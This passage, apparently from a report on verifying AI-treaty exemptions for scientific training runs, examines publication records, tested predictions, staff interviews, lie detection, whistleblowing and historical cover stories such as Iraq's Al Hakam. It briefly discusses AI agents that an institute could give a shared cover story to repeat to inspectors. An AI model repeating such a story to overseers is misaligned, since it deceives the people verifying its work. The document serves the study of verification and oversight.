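Patat and colleagues calculated from the usual publication delays that 78 per cent of the programmes that would ever publish should already have done so. Astronomers on about 40 per cent of the unpublished programmes said they were still working on the data. If all of those programmes eventually publish, 75 per cent of all programmes will have done so. This implies that 58.5 per cent of all programmes should already have published, and the corrected records showed 58.9 per cent. The answer was also less common among older programmes, as the formula predicts, so most of the astronomers were apparently telling the truth. An inspector could not test a single institute in this way, but the treaty agency could apply the method to all declared runs together and check whether one country claims to be still working on its data for longer than the others do.

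### Reasons for silence

The other reasons given in the European survey were also ordinary. Patat and colleagues received 965 replies and, where someone gave several reasons, divided the weight equally among them. Poor data accounted for 13 per cent and too little data for 10 per cent. Null or inconclusive results made up 12 per cent, though the team suspected that some astronomers were reluctant to admit to them. A lack of staff or money to finish the work accounted for another 10 per cent, and loss of interest in the question for only 2 per cent.

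A biology institute may have further reasons for not publishing, most of which leave records that an inspector can check. If it is waiting for a patent, it should have filed an application or at least have correspondence with a patent lawyer. El Gebaly and colleagues note that inventors often file before they publish, so work can appear in patents earlier than in papers. If the institute is withholding results because they could help someone make a dangerous virus, a biosafety committee should have discussed the risk, ideally before the inspector asked about missing papers. If the model failed, the laboratory's files should include the failed tests.

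The treaty itself could also keep honest scientists from publishing. Scher proposes that researchers whose work is close to what the treaty forbids should submit their results to the verification body before publishing them. He cites as precedent a 1951 American law that lets the government block publication of patent applications on national security grounds. If reviewers delayed a protein paper for a year under such a rule, inspectors should not count the delay against the institute. The verification body would need to record every paper it delays or refuses.

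### Counting papers and reading them

The evidence does not support suspecting a project because it published few papers per FLOP. *Comparing the Consumption of CPU Hours with Scientific Output* (Knepper and Börner, 2016) cites an earlier study of XSEDE and its predecessor that found no strong link between the computing a project used and the number of papers it produced. A link appeared only when the researchers compared whole fields. Boudou and McKeon found that scientists published about 15 per cent more when the share of their computing needs that was met rose by 10 percentage points. But this result concerns how much a project gains from extra computing, and an inspector cannot use it to work out how many papers a particular run should produce.

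The counts can also be unreliable. Knepper and Börner started with 2,882 entries that XSEDE users had made in its publication database. After removing 222 that described preparatory work and discarding records their software could not read, they had 1,641 left. ALMA avoids much of this trouble by requiring authors to give the project code for any data they use, and its staff watch for new preprints and remind authors who forget. An AI treaty could require every paper that uses an exempt model to state the registration number of the model's training run.

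With that number, the inspector can find the papers and check whether they answer the declared question. In the whaling case, the court gave little weight to Japan's two papers because neither concerned the programme's objectives. Suppose the protein institute publishes six papers after its run. Three describe faster training software, two report predictions from the seven-hour pilot run, and one uses the full model to predict where drugs bind to bacterial enzymes. Only the last of the six reports a result that required 28 days on 512 chips.

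Even that paper should show what the extra computing achieved. The institute can run the full model and the three-day model on the same 200 unreleased protein structures and publish both models' errors. If the full model is no better, the scientific purpose may still be genuine, since training runs sometimes disappoint, but the institute would have a weak case for another run of the same size. The three software papers may be a normal by-product of the work, or they may be what interests whoever paid for the extra engineers. The inspector should therefore look up who cites them and check whether the methods also work on text.

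### Tested predictions and outside users

A laboratory test is harder to stage than a paper because the outcome does not depend on how well anyone writes. Suppose that the institute names 20 small molecules and predicts that each will block a particular enzyme. It deposits the list with the treaty agency before an independent laboratory tests them. With invented figures, a molecule picked by guesswork works 5 per cent of the time and one picked by a good model 30 per cent of the time:

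| | Good model | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least 4 of the 20 work | 89 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

The likelihood ratio is about 56, far higher than for any document considered so far. At $2,000 a test, the experiment costs $40,000. The result is strong evidence that somebody has a good model, but it does not show that the model came from the declared run, because the institute could have taken its predictions from a public protein model. The inspector should therefore have a saved copy of the declared model produce the list again, and should include molecules chosen by the best public model in the same experiment. If the public model does equally well, the institute has to explain why it needed its own.

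The laboratory must also be independent in practice. If the institute pays the laboratory, chooses the molecules and sees the results first, the institute can report only the successes. An inspector can prevent this by choosing which predictions to test and having the laboratory send its results to the institute and the agency at the same time.

To pass such a test without cheating, a declarant has to train a working protein model and hire people who understand enzymes. By then the staged project has become real research of the kind the exemption was meant to protect. Strict testing may therefore lead a patient cheat to do sincere research and add a second use that the test cannot detect, instead of staging a purpose.

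Use by outsiders is valuable for a similar reason, provided that they have put their own money or laboratory time into testing the predictions. A declarant can inflate downloads with a script and arrange for friendly authors to cite its papers, but it would find it much harder to persuade a foreign drug company to spend six months making molecules suggested by a useless model. The inspector should look for users who have made this kind of investment and ask them what they did with the results, including the failures.

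Outside use can also be evidence of a scientific purpose when the team publishes nothing. ALMA makes most of its data public after twelve months, and Stoehr and colleagues found that in 14 per cent of the projects with a publication, all the papers came from outsiders. A treaty could similarly require an institute to open an exempt model to other scientists a year after training. Where releasing a biological model would be dangerous, the institute could instead keep it private and run approved requests for outside users. Few requests would not prove much, because a narrow model may interest only a dozen laboratories, but the inspector can check whether the users named in the registered plan made any.

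### The falling cost of a plausible paper

Companies known as paper mills have been selling authorship of fabricated or worthless articles since before AI could write them, often to scientists who need publications for promotion. Reese Richardson and colleagues at Northwestern University estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, ten times as fast as the scientific literature. They also traced nearly a third of the retracted articles at one large journal, *PLOS ONE*, to 45 of its editors. Their findings weaken the assumption that editors and referees are always outside a declarant's control. An inspector should give more weight to a paper if the journal's editors have no connection with its authors, and very little if the journal accepts almost everything.

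AI can now write papers and, in some fields, do the research as well. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its software to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. The reviewers scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance, and the company then withdrew it as planned. Workshops have lower standards than main conferences, and one paper is a small sample, but workshop papers are enough for a declarant who only needs a respectable list of publications.

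In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Readers can check a formal proof without trusting the people who ran the model. They cannot check a protein paper this way, because reading it does not establish whether an enzyme behaved as reported. A long list of results also does not show that an institute's training was narrow if a hidden general-purpose model can produce hundreds of papers in the declared science.

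Papers, like notebooks, are weaker evidence when they are easy to forge. In the XSEDE figures, 76 per cent of honest projects had at least one paper. If the share of staged projects with a paper rose from 20 to 70 per cent (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio in favour of honest science would fall from 3.8 to about 1.1, and the existence of a paper would hardly be worth recording.

Papers that a team published before plausible text became easy to produce keep their value as evidence, as long as the journal or database that holds them can confirm the date. So do physical results that outsiders have obtained for themselves and models that independent groups continue to use. New papers are still useful for finding such evidence. The inspector should read the methods section for the names of the laboratory that ran the tests, the enzyme supplier and the database that holds the measurements,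 and contact each of them without going through the institute.

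## Interviews with staff

An inspector can telephone the partner laboratory and ask its staff what the institute wanted from them. Questioning the institute's own employees is more delicate, because they depend on the declarant for their salaries and, if the declarant is a state, perhaps for their safety. But they are often the only people who can explain why the records look as they do.

### The right to ask

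Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may question "any facility personnel in the presence of representatives" of the inspected state. A representative can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team submits the question to the state in writing and the state replies, so the employee who knows the answer may never give it. Inspectors can note a refusal, with any explanation, in the part of their report on the state's cooperation.

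Nuclear inspectors have less authority to interview staff. Neither the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement nor a later supplement, the Additional Protocol, gives them a general right to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the supplement requires states to disclose their fuel-cycle research and allows inspectors to visit at short notice and collect environmental samples. Inspectors do talk to plant staff, but they need the state's cooperation to reach a particular person. When the IAEA sought access to individuals in Iran in 2005, it described this as going beyond Iran's formal obligations.

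*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* of November 2002 gave inspectors in Iraq much wider powers. They could interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country, without an Iraqi observer, and could help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Iraq accepted these terms under threat of war, and no state is likely to accept them just to train a protein model.

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for interviews with researchers, which would not cover the clerk who ordered the chips. But the verification body could require the institute, as a condition of approving the run, to make anyone who worked on it available for interview and to let them speak alone if they wish.

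### Whom to ask, and about what

A declarant will usually offer its director or a spokesman. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations recorded by an American national laboratory, one of the IAEA staff who worked on Iraq in the 1990s recalled that Iraq at first produced people who had been briefed to speak but did not really know the subject. Their mistakes added inconsistencies that both sides then wasted time resolving. Some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not make sense of an Iraqi centrifuge design. It took two years for Iraq to produce the man who knew the design, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes. An honest institute therefore also benefits from offering people who know the work.

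Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employee who might know about a violation. Besides researchers and engineers, they include the officials who ordered it, the staff who run the computing cluster, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments. For the protein model, an inspector might start with these:

| Person | Question about ordinary work | Record for comparison |
|---|---|---|
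| Junior engineer | What happened the last time a job crashed overnight? | Error reports, job queue |
| Data preparer | Which files gave you the most trouble? | Data preparation notes |
| Purchasing clerk | Who complained when the chips arrived late? | Invoices, supplier's emails |
| Laboratory technician | Which enzyme was hardest to keep stable? | Freezer inventory, partner's results |
| Former employee | What was each person in your office working on when you left? | Registered plan, staff lists |

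Former employees no longer depend on the institute for a salary, but some leave with a grudge, so the inspector should ask them for facts that can be checked rather than their opinion of the project.

The inspector should compile the list of staff from the job queue, door-access logs and the contribution statements in papers, because the institute could leave someone off its own list. It could also send an impostor. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the group against publications and social media, testing whether people have the knowledge their jobs require, and asking whether the number of staff is normal for such a project. Public lists name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A protein model would need far fewer, but a list of eight people for a month-long run on 512 chips would be surprising.

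Choosing interviewees at random is a poor way to look for a second use. Suppose that 60 people work on the project and six know about the second use: the four engineers whom the biologists could not account for and two managers. Suppose also that each of the six, if interviewed, has a one-in-four chance of giving something away. If the inspector interviews ten people at random, the chance of learning something is about 23 per cent. If the inspector interviews all six, it is

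1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82 per cent

The real advantage is smaller if the six have rehearsed together, because their chances are then not independent. The comparison still shows why the biologists' list of needs should guide the choice of interviewees.

The inspector should interview staff separately, preferably on the same day so that they cannot compare notes. A good subject is an event that everyone remembers but nobody would think to rehearse. For example, if the run stopped on its eleventh day because a cooling pump failed, the inspector can ask four people how they heard about it, what they did while they waited, and whether anyone told the biologists. Honest accounts usually agree on the main facts and differ on details, but if all four people use the same unusual phrase, they have probably been coached.

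Interviewees should answer before they see the records. If an engineer remembers a two-hour delay and the error report shows two days, the inspector can ask about the difference. An engineer who had seen the report first would have said two days. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a partial restart after two hours.

Repeating a question can also clear a declarant of suspicion. An IAEA staff member in the PNNL conversations could not understand why two Iraqi teams that should have worked together had no contact. He asked many times and did not believe the answers until he questioned both teams at the same table and saw how much they hated each other. He also had a rule never to tell an interviewee "you're lying", because someone who repeats an official line is doing their job, and insulting them would make it harder to learn anything else.

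### Iraq's biologists

UNSCOM (1999), the UN commission responsible for disarming Iraq after the 1991 war, listed interviews with weapons staff as one of its five main forms of work. Some of the hardest were with biologists from Al Hakam, a remote plant south-west of Baghdad that Iraq said made pesticide and an additive for chicken feed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* describes these interviews as the inspectors remembered them.

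The inspectors questioned the scientists in Baghdad hotels, and Iraqi officials insisted that a minder attend every interview. Jonathan Tucker, who inspected the plant in 1995, said that people knew they could be "signing their death warrant" if they said too much. According to Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's bioweapons team, the minders used eye contact, gestures and coughs to stop scientists from revealing information. Some scientists changed their stories mid-interview, one of them after ducking under the table several times. Others could not explain the details of the legitimate jobs they supposedly did. Rihab Taha, the head of Iraq's biology division, smashed a chair in frustration after a difficult session.

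The smashed chair and the nervousness are weak evidence. An honest feed chemist would also be frightened in a room with a government minder, and an innocent manager might lose her temper after hours of accusations. The signals show that the minders wanted to control the answers, but an official might do that to protect an unrelated secret. The scientists' inability to explain their work is much stronger evidence, because someone who has spent years making a chicken feed additive can describe a spoiled batch even when afraid.

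The inspectors also discovered that the whole biotechnology team from Salman Pak, a known bioweapons site, now worked together at Al Hakam. They could establish this from names and employment histories, without relying on anyone's honesty about the plant. This evidence was not conclusive, because a country that gives up a weapons programme has to employ its biologists somewhere, but the inspectors now knew whom to question.

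After inspectors traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the food for microorganisms, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. The interviews did not produce a confession, but they helped inspectors interpret other import records by letting them follow project code names from one person to the next.

The testimony improved after Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. According to the PNNL conversations, nuclear inspectors could then talk to anyone who had worked on a given report. They learned that some of the achievements described in the reports were exaggerated, because staff had told their superiors that all was going well. Inspectors who could not talk to those staff would have overestimated the programme.

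### Private interviews in 2002 and 2003

Resolution 1441 was meant to remove the minders. UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, began inspections in November 2002. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reported that UNMOVIC had asked 13 people for private interviews and had held none. One man came to the hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness. In February 2003 a biologist and a missile expert arrived for their appointments but rejected the conditions, according to UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003).

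Private interviews eventually took place. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes three held without an Iraqi witness in the room. One, with a senior scientist, lasted about four hours, and the other two lasted about two and a half hours each. By the time the inspectors left on 18 March, UNMOVIC had held 14 of the 54 private interviews it had requested since January, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

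The IAEA had more success. It interviewed 17 people, choosing both whom to interview and where. According to its account, reproduced by the Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation of the war, the interviewees first refused to talk without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if someone taped the conversation. In the end, two spoke in private without a tape. The IAEA found most of the interviews significantly helpful.

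Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that Iraq seemed to have encouraged interviewees not to ask for minders or for their interviews to be taped, as the Iraq Inquiry also records. He added that inspectors could hardly ensure that interviews inside Iraq were free from undue influence, and that he intended to request interviews abroad. The war began before any interviews abroad took place.

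The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Many of the scientists who refused private interviews therefore probably had no current weapons work to hide, although it was natural at the time to interpret their refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. They had other reasons to want a witness or a tape, which could prove to their own government that they had not said more than they should. If half of honest scientists in such a country would refuse a private interview, the likelihood ratio of a refusal would be only 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, even if every dishonest scientist refused.

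The failure to hold interviews still mattered, because Iraq claimed to have destroyed its weapons without keeping full records. UNMOVIC (2003) named testimony from people who had taken part as one kind of evidence that could settle the open questions. Iraq supplied lists of these people, including some who had helped destroy anthrax, but the inspectors left before they could interview them. If a declarant is honest but has poor records, it needs its staff to speak freely even more than the inspector does.

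### Truthful people who are wrong about the purpose

An employee may describe a project honestly but incorrectly, a possibility not considered so far. For example, from the 1970s the Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the authorities gave different people different cover stories, known as legends. The open legend was that the institutes developed civilian products such as vaccines and pesticides. A more secret one, for people who needed to know that the military was involved, was that the work was for defence against biological attack. Only people with a higher clearance learned that the programme was also developing weapons.

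A junior scientist who believed the first legend would have passed every test described above. She could explain her experiments, remember the spoiled batches and agree with her colleagues, because everything she described had happened. The sincerity and notebooks of the protein model's biologists are therefore no evidence against a second use. A believable cover story also makes a secret much easier to keep, because the people who believe it don't know the secret and can't leak it.

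An inspector can still learn from such people by asking what they have seen rather than what the project is for. They may know who requested a measurement, who received the results, and which meetings or rooms were closed to them. A vaccine researcher might have wondered why somebody kept asking how long a microbe survives in the air. A biologist at the institute might recall that the engineers twice delayed her evaluation of the model to run tests that nobody explained. The inspector can follow up on those tests even if the biologist doesn't know what they were for.

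The inspector should also interview people with different levels of clearance and compare the purposes they give. If the biologists say the model is for antibiotics and a manager says in confidence that it is for biodefence, the inspector learns that they have heard different accounts, but not whether either is true.

Junior staff may also not know which facts they are supposed to hide. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. According to David Kelly, one of the British experts, a junior employee at the Vector institute in Siberia told them that the laboratory was working with smallpox virus, and more senior staff then denied it. Only two laboratories had international approval to keep the virus, and Vector was not one of them. The employee's remark gave the visitors a fact to pursue, though it did not establish what the work was for.

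### How well people detect lies

Inspectors should not rely on their impression of whether someone is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 research reports, with 24,483 judges in all, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). In these experiments people watched or listened to others who were either lying or telling the truth, and judged them without special aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They called 47 per cent of the lies and 39 per cent of the truthful statements deceptive. The likelihood ratio of the verdict "lying" is therefore

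0.47 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.2

Experts, such as police officers, were no better than other people at detecting lies. Many of the lies were trivial, and an engineer with more to lose might behave differently when lying, but an honest engineer who was frightened might also behave differently.

Questions that liars do not expect work better. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Aldert Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed the members of pairs about a lunch at a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there, while others had only prepared a story about it. Lying pairs gave closely matching answers to the obvious questions, which they had prepared for, but matched less well when the interviewer asked where things were in the restaurant or told them to draw its layout. By comparing the answers, particularly the drawings, the researchers could classify up to 80 per cent of liars and truth-tellers correctly. If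 mistakes were equally common in both groups, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4. At the institute, an inspector could ask two engineers who claim to have worked together on the cooling failure to sketch where everyone sat that night.

Holding back evidence also helps. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had 82 Swedish police trainees each question a volunteer who was either guilty or innocent of a mock theft. The researchers had taught half of the trainees to ask about the facts first and reveal the evidence later. These trainees judged correctly about 85 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for the others.

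These results are better, but they come from volunteers who told one simple lie about something that had just happened. The institute's staff may have had months to prepare, and honest people forget details of a night six months ago. The questions will also stop being surprising once staff at the first few laboratories have described their inspections to others, so the verification body should keep changing them.

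The polygraph, which measures breathing, pulse and sweating during questions, seems to avoid the problem of human judgement. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It selected 57 studies that met its minimum standards, most of them about specific incidents such as a mock crime. It found that the test did much better than chance but was far from perfect. Screening employees is harder, because few of them are guilty and the questions are vague. The council illustrated this with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and a test more accurate than most of the evidence supported:

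| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail |
|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 |
| To spare most innocent people | 2 of 10 | 39 |

At the stricter setting, fewer than one in 200 of the people who fail are spies. The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening staff. If an inspector used the same setting to test all 60 people at an institute where everyone was honest, about ten would fail. If six of the 60 were hiding a second use, about 13 would fail, so the inspector could hardly tell the two cases apart.

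Scher nevertheless includes polygraphs and research into better lie detection among his mechanisms. He acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. That is reasonable only if the investigation is cheap and harmless to the ten honest people who failed. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing more reliable lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their objection is strong, since a reliable detector would be just as useful for finding dissidents.

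### Channels for people who want to talk

Interviewers have to persuade employees to talk, while whistleblowers come forward themselves. Scher and Thiergart rate both interviews and whistleblower programmes as feasible within a year, a rating they give to few technical methods. Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Because large rewards can attract false accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone else can confirm.

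The larger problem is how staff can report safely. Ordinary encrypted messages do not protect someone whose computer is under surveillance or who works in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues propose that the verification body secure a building near the employer's offices and the employer regularly send all the relevant staff there. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long the conversation lasted.

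Employees could also use these visits to check the declaration. Baker and colleagues describe a procedure in which the employer loads its claims onto a computer and the employee reads the parts about their own work. Representatives of both sides stand where they cannot see the screen. This is especially helpful for detecting a second use, because the employee does not need to know about it. For example, a biologist might read that six engineers spent the year supporting her group and realise she has met only two of them.

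Baker and colleagues do not know how well any of this would work against a determined state, which could limit involvement to a small group of loyal, closely watched people. Staff can report a staged project more easily, because anyone asked to invent protein experiments knows something is wrong.

Signed statements from staff, which Scher also proposes, need even less preparation. He models them on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar penalty might make a manager ask more questions before signing, but it has little force if the state that would prosecute the manager also ordered the lie. A biologist who believes a cover story will sign in good faith, so the statement should cover facts each person knows, such as the purpose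 of every large job they submitted.

### Auditors who stay

An outsider who works at the institute every day can learn things that nobody would mention in an interview, such as who eats lunch together and which meetings go quiet when a stranger enters. Scher proposes full-time auditors in selected organisations. His precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. But those inspectors watch equipment and procedures under their own country's law. An auditor at a protein institute might come from a rival state and would have to recognise an unexplained experiment among hundreds of legitimate ones. Auditors who stay for years may also become too friendly with the people they watch, so the verification body would need to rotate them.

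AI companies may soon provide some experience of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing an accord with the White House that includes outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that invites evaluators can restrict what they see or ask them to leave, and none of these commitments concerns the purpose of a scientific run. But if the evaluators publish how much access they had and what it allowed them to learn, treaty drafters will have a better precedent than power stations.

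### Fear, reprisals and trade secrets

Interviewing someone in private does not remove their fear if they have to go home afterwards. Resolution 1441 dealt with this by allowing interviews abroad, but one of the IAEA staff in the PNNL conversations was always skeptical of the idea, because interviewees would be no freer to speak with their families left behind. The resolution also let inspectors take family members out, but an interviewee's parents, cousins and colleagues would probably stay. Anyone who left with a whole household would also make it obvious that they had something to say.

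Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. For the protein model, routine interviews would probably protect staff better than a neutral location. If everyone on the project has a private interview of the same length twice a year, an employer cannot infer anything from attendance. The inspector should also avoid using a detail in a later question if only one person could have supplied it. The inspector may have to wait until a record or a second witness provides the same information, even if this delays the inquiry.

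Scher suggests that national leaders should publicly tell researchers that taking part in forbidden work is a serious offence, even under orders, and encourage them to report it. He cites a 1973 order in which the head of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A researcher could later quote such an instruction in their own defence. The instruction offers little protection if the leader who gave it also ordered the secret project.

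The institute has legitimate secrets, such as an unpublished drug target. To protect them, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on the questions or information that interviews with employees may cover. Employees could then tell the institute if an inspector pressed them for secrets. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries as interviewers, which may make a rival state less afraid of spying.

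However, an agreed list of questions would ruin the method that works best in the experiments, which depends on asking questions the employee does not expect. The two sides could instead agree on the subjects and leave the wording to the inspector. An employee can say who telephoned whom on the night of the cooling failure without revealing anything about a drug target. If a question touches on a secret, the employee can decline to answer, and the inspector can look for the same fact in the records, under whatever protection both sides have accepted for them.

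### When there are few people to ask

These methods work only if enough people know what happened, and AI agents may do much of the work before an agreement takes effect. Suppose that agents replace most of the engineers and only two people need to know about a second use. If each person still has a one-in-four chance of giving something away, the chance that at least one does falls from 82 to 44 per cent, even if the inspector interviews both. Scher notes that most AI research currently requires both human experts and computing, and that a project with sufficiently capable AI would require only computing. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI today. Inspectors can currently ask why someone with such rare skills is working on a protein model, but an agent's assignment would not raise the same question, because agents can be copied and have no careers.

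The remaining staff also become harder to judge. The Iraqi scientists aroused suspicion because they could not explain their jobs. An honest engineer who let an agent write the training code may be unable to explain that code, so the same failure would be much weaker evidence against the institute. The inspector should ask such an engineer about the decisions people still made, such as what to tell the agent to do and which results to reject, and about who asked for the work.

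Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI can do all the engineering, some human staff will remain, including managers, data-centre maintenance workers and people who oversee the AI systems. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train those AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could skip or undo that training, but the people involved might reveal it.

An inspector could also question the agents directly, but their answers would deserve little trust if the institute controls their instructions and memory. The institute could give every copy the same cover story, and each would repeat it even with no minder present.

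## How a civilian purpose has been staged

Iraq and Iran each told international inspectors that a site was civilian and supported the claim with real products or official papers. Iraq later admitted that its plant had made biological weapons agents. Iran has admitted nothing, and much of the evidence against its account comes from documents that Israel seized in Tehran. Inspectors suspected both sites early on but had little evidence for years.

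### Al Hakam

Iraq built Al Hakam, the plant whose biologists UNSCOM struggled to interview, between March and December 1988. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, no foreign contractor took part, and officials ordered equipment in the name of other organisations. Workers began producing botulinum toxin there in 1989 and anthrax in 1990. Nobody abroad had identified the site as a weapons plant, so it came through the 1991 war undamaged.

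In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. In May it declared Al Hakam a legitimate plant that would one day make vaccines or products such as single-cell protein, a feed additive made of dried yeast or other microbes. Before the first biological inspectors arrived, Iraqi officials cleaned and renovated the production sites, removed documents and prepared cover stories. In September inspectors took samples from Al Hakam's equipment, and an outside laboratory found no weapons agents in them.

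The inspectors were still suspicious. Their report listed air-defence units around the site, bunker-like buildings set far apart, hurried and secret construction, equipment from other sites, and a weak economic case for making feed and pesticide there. None of this proved weapons work, and a country at war might well put air defences around a vaccine plant. Iraq also handled dangerous microbes in the plant with few barriers against their escape. The inspectors would not have taken that risk, and they wrongly assumed that nobody else would.

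Inspectors returned for one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993, and began regular monitoring only in 1994. By then Al Hakam was making what Iraq had declared. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a longer history of the programme, describes its products:

| Product | Reported output | What testers and users found |
|---|---|---|
| Feed protein from brewery waste | 4.4 tonnes in late 1992, 9.8 in 1993, 6.1 in the first eleven months of 1994 | Suitable for fish |
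| Feed protein from yeast grown on alcohol | About 150 kilograms in all by late 1994 | Suitable for chickens when mixed with other feed |
| Bacterial pesticide in clay powder | 40 to 50 tonnes a year, 1993–1995 | Many batches inactive, and farmers disliked it |
| Bacterial fertiliser | 160 litres in two batches | Awaiting official approval in late 1994 |

A dairy was testing the plant's yoghurt cultures, and a bread company in Mosul was testing baker's yeast from the plant. An inspector who asked for paperwork could have seen records of brewery waste deliveries and of feeding trials with a university, along with batch numbers and quality reports from another institute, and all of these documents could have been accurate.

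The pesticide reports are more revealing than the rest. A researcher at the Tuwaitha institute tested each batch on moth larvae, and in July 1995 the samples killed between 13 and 23 per cent of them. He told inspectors that the product was then too weak to use, but that he had never followed up poor results with Al Hakam. He had not visited the plant, and its staff had not visited him. Farmers complained that the powder was so fine that it drifted away. Bad pesticide is weak evidence of a false purpose, since a state factory short of spare parts could easily make it. The lack of contact is stronger evidence, because people who needed the pesticide to work would have wanted to know why it didn't. Al Hakam did plan to make coarser granules, which counts a little in its favour.

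The expansion plans are also hard to explain. Iraq was putting up a building for a 50,000-litre fermenter that would make about 500 tonnes of feed protein a year, more than 3,000 times the roughly 150 kilograms that fermentation at Al Hakam had produced in total. UNMOVIC thought the expansion may well have been part of a deception plan to preserve the plant's capabilities. The staff would have kept up their skills in fermentation and drying, and sales might have brought in some money.

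Inspectors also recalled monthly records that did not add up and fermenters of the wrong size for the declared products. The fermenters may have an innocent explanation, because sanctions kept Iraq from buying new ones and Al Hakam took over vessels from a water research centre and an older feed project. Carelessness could also explain some gaps in the plant's declarations. In December 1994 inspectors listed 22 microorganisms there, six of which Iraq had to report. Al Hakam had left out four of the six, although Tuwaitha had reported two of those four. Inspectors had also recognised the whole biotechnology team from the Salman Pak weapons site, as the previous section described.

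The evidence that broke the cover story came from companies abroad. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 42 tonnes of growth medium, and inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes:

42 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 20 tonnes to explain

Iraq said that hospitals had needed the growth medium for diagnostic tests and that rioters had destroyed much of the missing stock after the war. But hospitals buy growth medium in small packets, and much of Iraq's had arrived in large drums. Al Hakam's declared products could not account for it either, because the plant's staff grew the pesticide bacterium on cheese whey and a by-product of maize, and made nearly all the feed from brewery waste.

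The missing 20 tonnes did not show what anyone had grown, and theft or spoilage might have explained part of the gap. But the quantity was far too large for the users Iraq had named, and the sellers had no reason to support Iraq's story. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam. It destroyed the plant under UN supervision the following year, and samples from dump sites there contained raised levels of anthrax spores.

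After Hussein Kamel defected that August, Iraq named two more production sites that the inspectors had missed. One was a plant at Al Dawrah that a foreign company had built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine. In 1990 the weapons programme took it over, stopped vaccine production and made botulinum toxin there, which required little more than some extra brick walls. Inspectors visited from 1991 to 1995 and saw that the plant could make the toxin, but they judged it legitimate because they noticed no change to its original design.

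UN monitors found no evidence that Iraq resumed biological weapons work after 1991, so Al Hakam probably made only the feed and pesticide while inspectors were visiting. Iraq had lied about why it built the plant and what the plant had already produced, and perhaps also about why it wanted to keep it.

### Gchine

Gchine is a uranium mine near Bandar Abbas in southern Iran, with a mill that turns the ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. Iran declared it to the IAEA in May 2004 and said the civilian Atomic Energy Organisation had always been responsible for it. The IAEA wanted to know how a newly founded company with little experience with uranium had built the mill so quickly.

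Iran's answer is in paragraphs 25 to 34 of the IAEA report GOV/2008/4. Iran said the Atomic Energy Organisation had planned the mine in the 1990s but lacked the money until its five-year plan for 1999 to 2003. By Iran's account, the organisation decided on 25 August 1999 to build the mill and hired Kimia Maadan, a company registered on 4 May 2000, whose core staff came from the organisation's own ore-processing centre. Gchine was its only project. The company got into financial trouble, stopped work in June 2003 when its contract ended, and left the company register on 8 June. Iran supplied documents for the registration and deregistration.

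Inspectors had been asking about Gchine for several years, and much of this material was new to them. They concluded that the documents supported Iran's explanation and were consistent with what they already knew. The IAEA closed the question on the same terms as its question about polonium.

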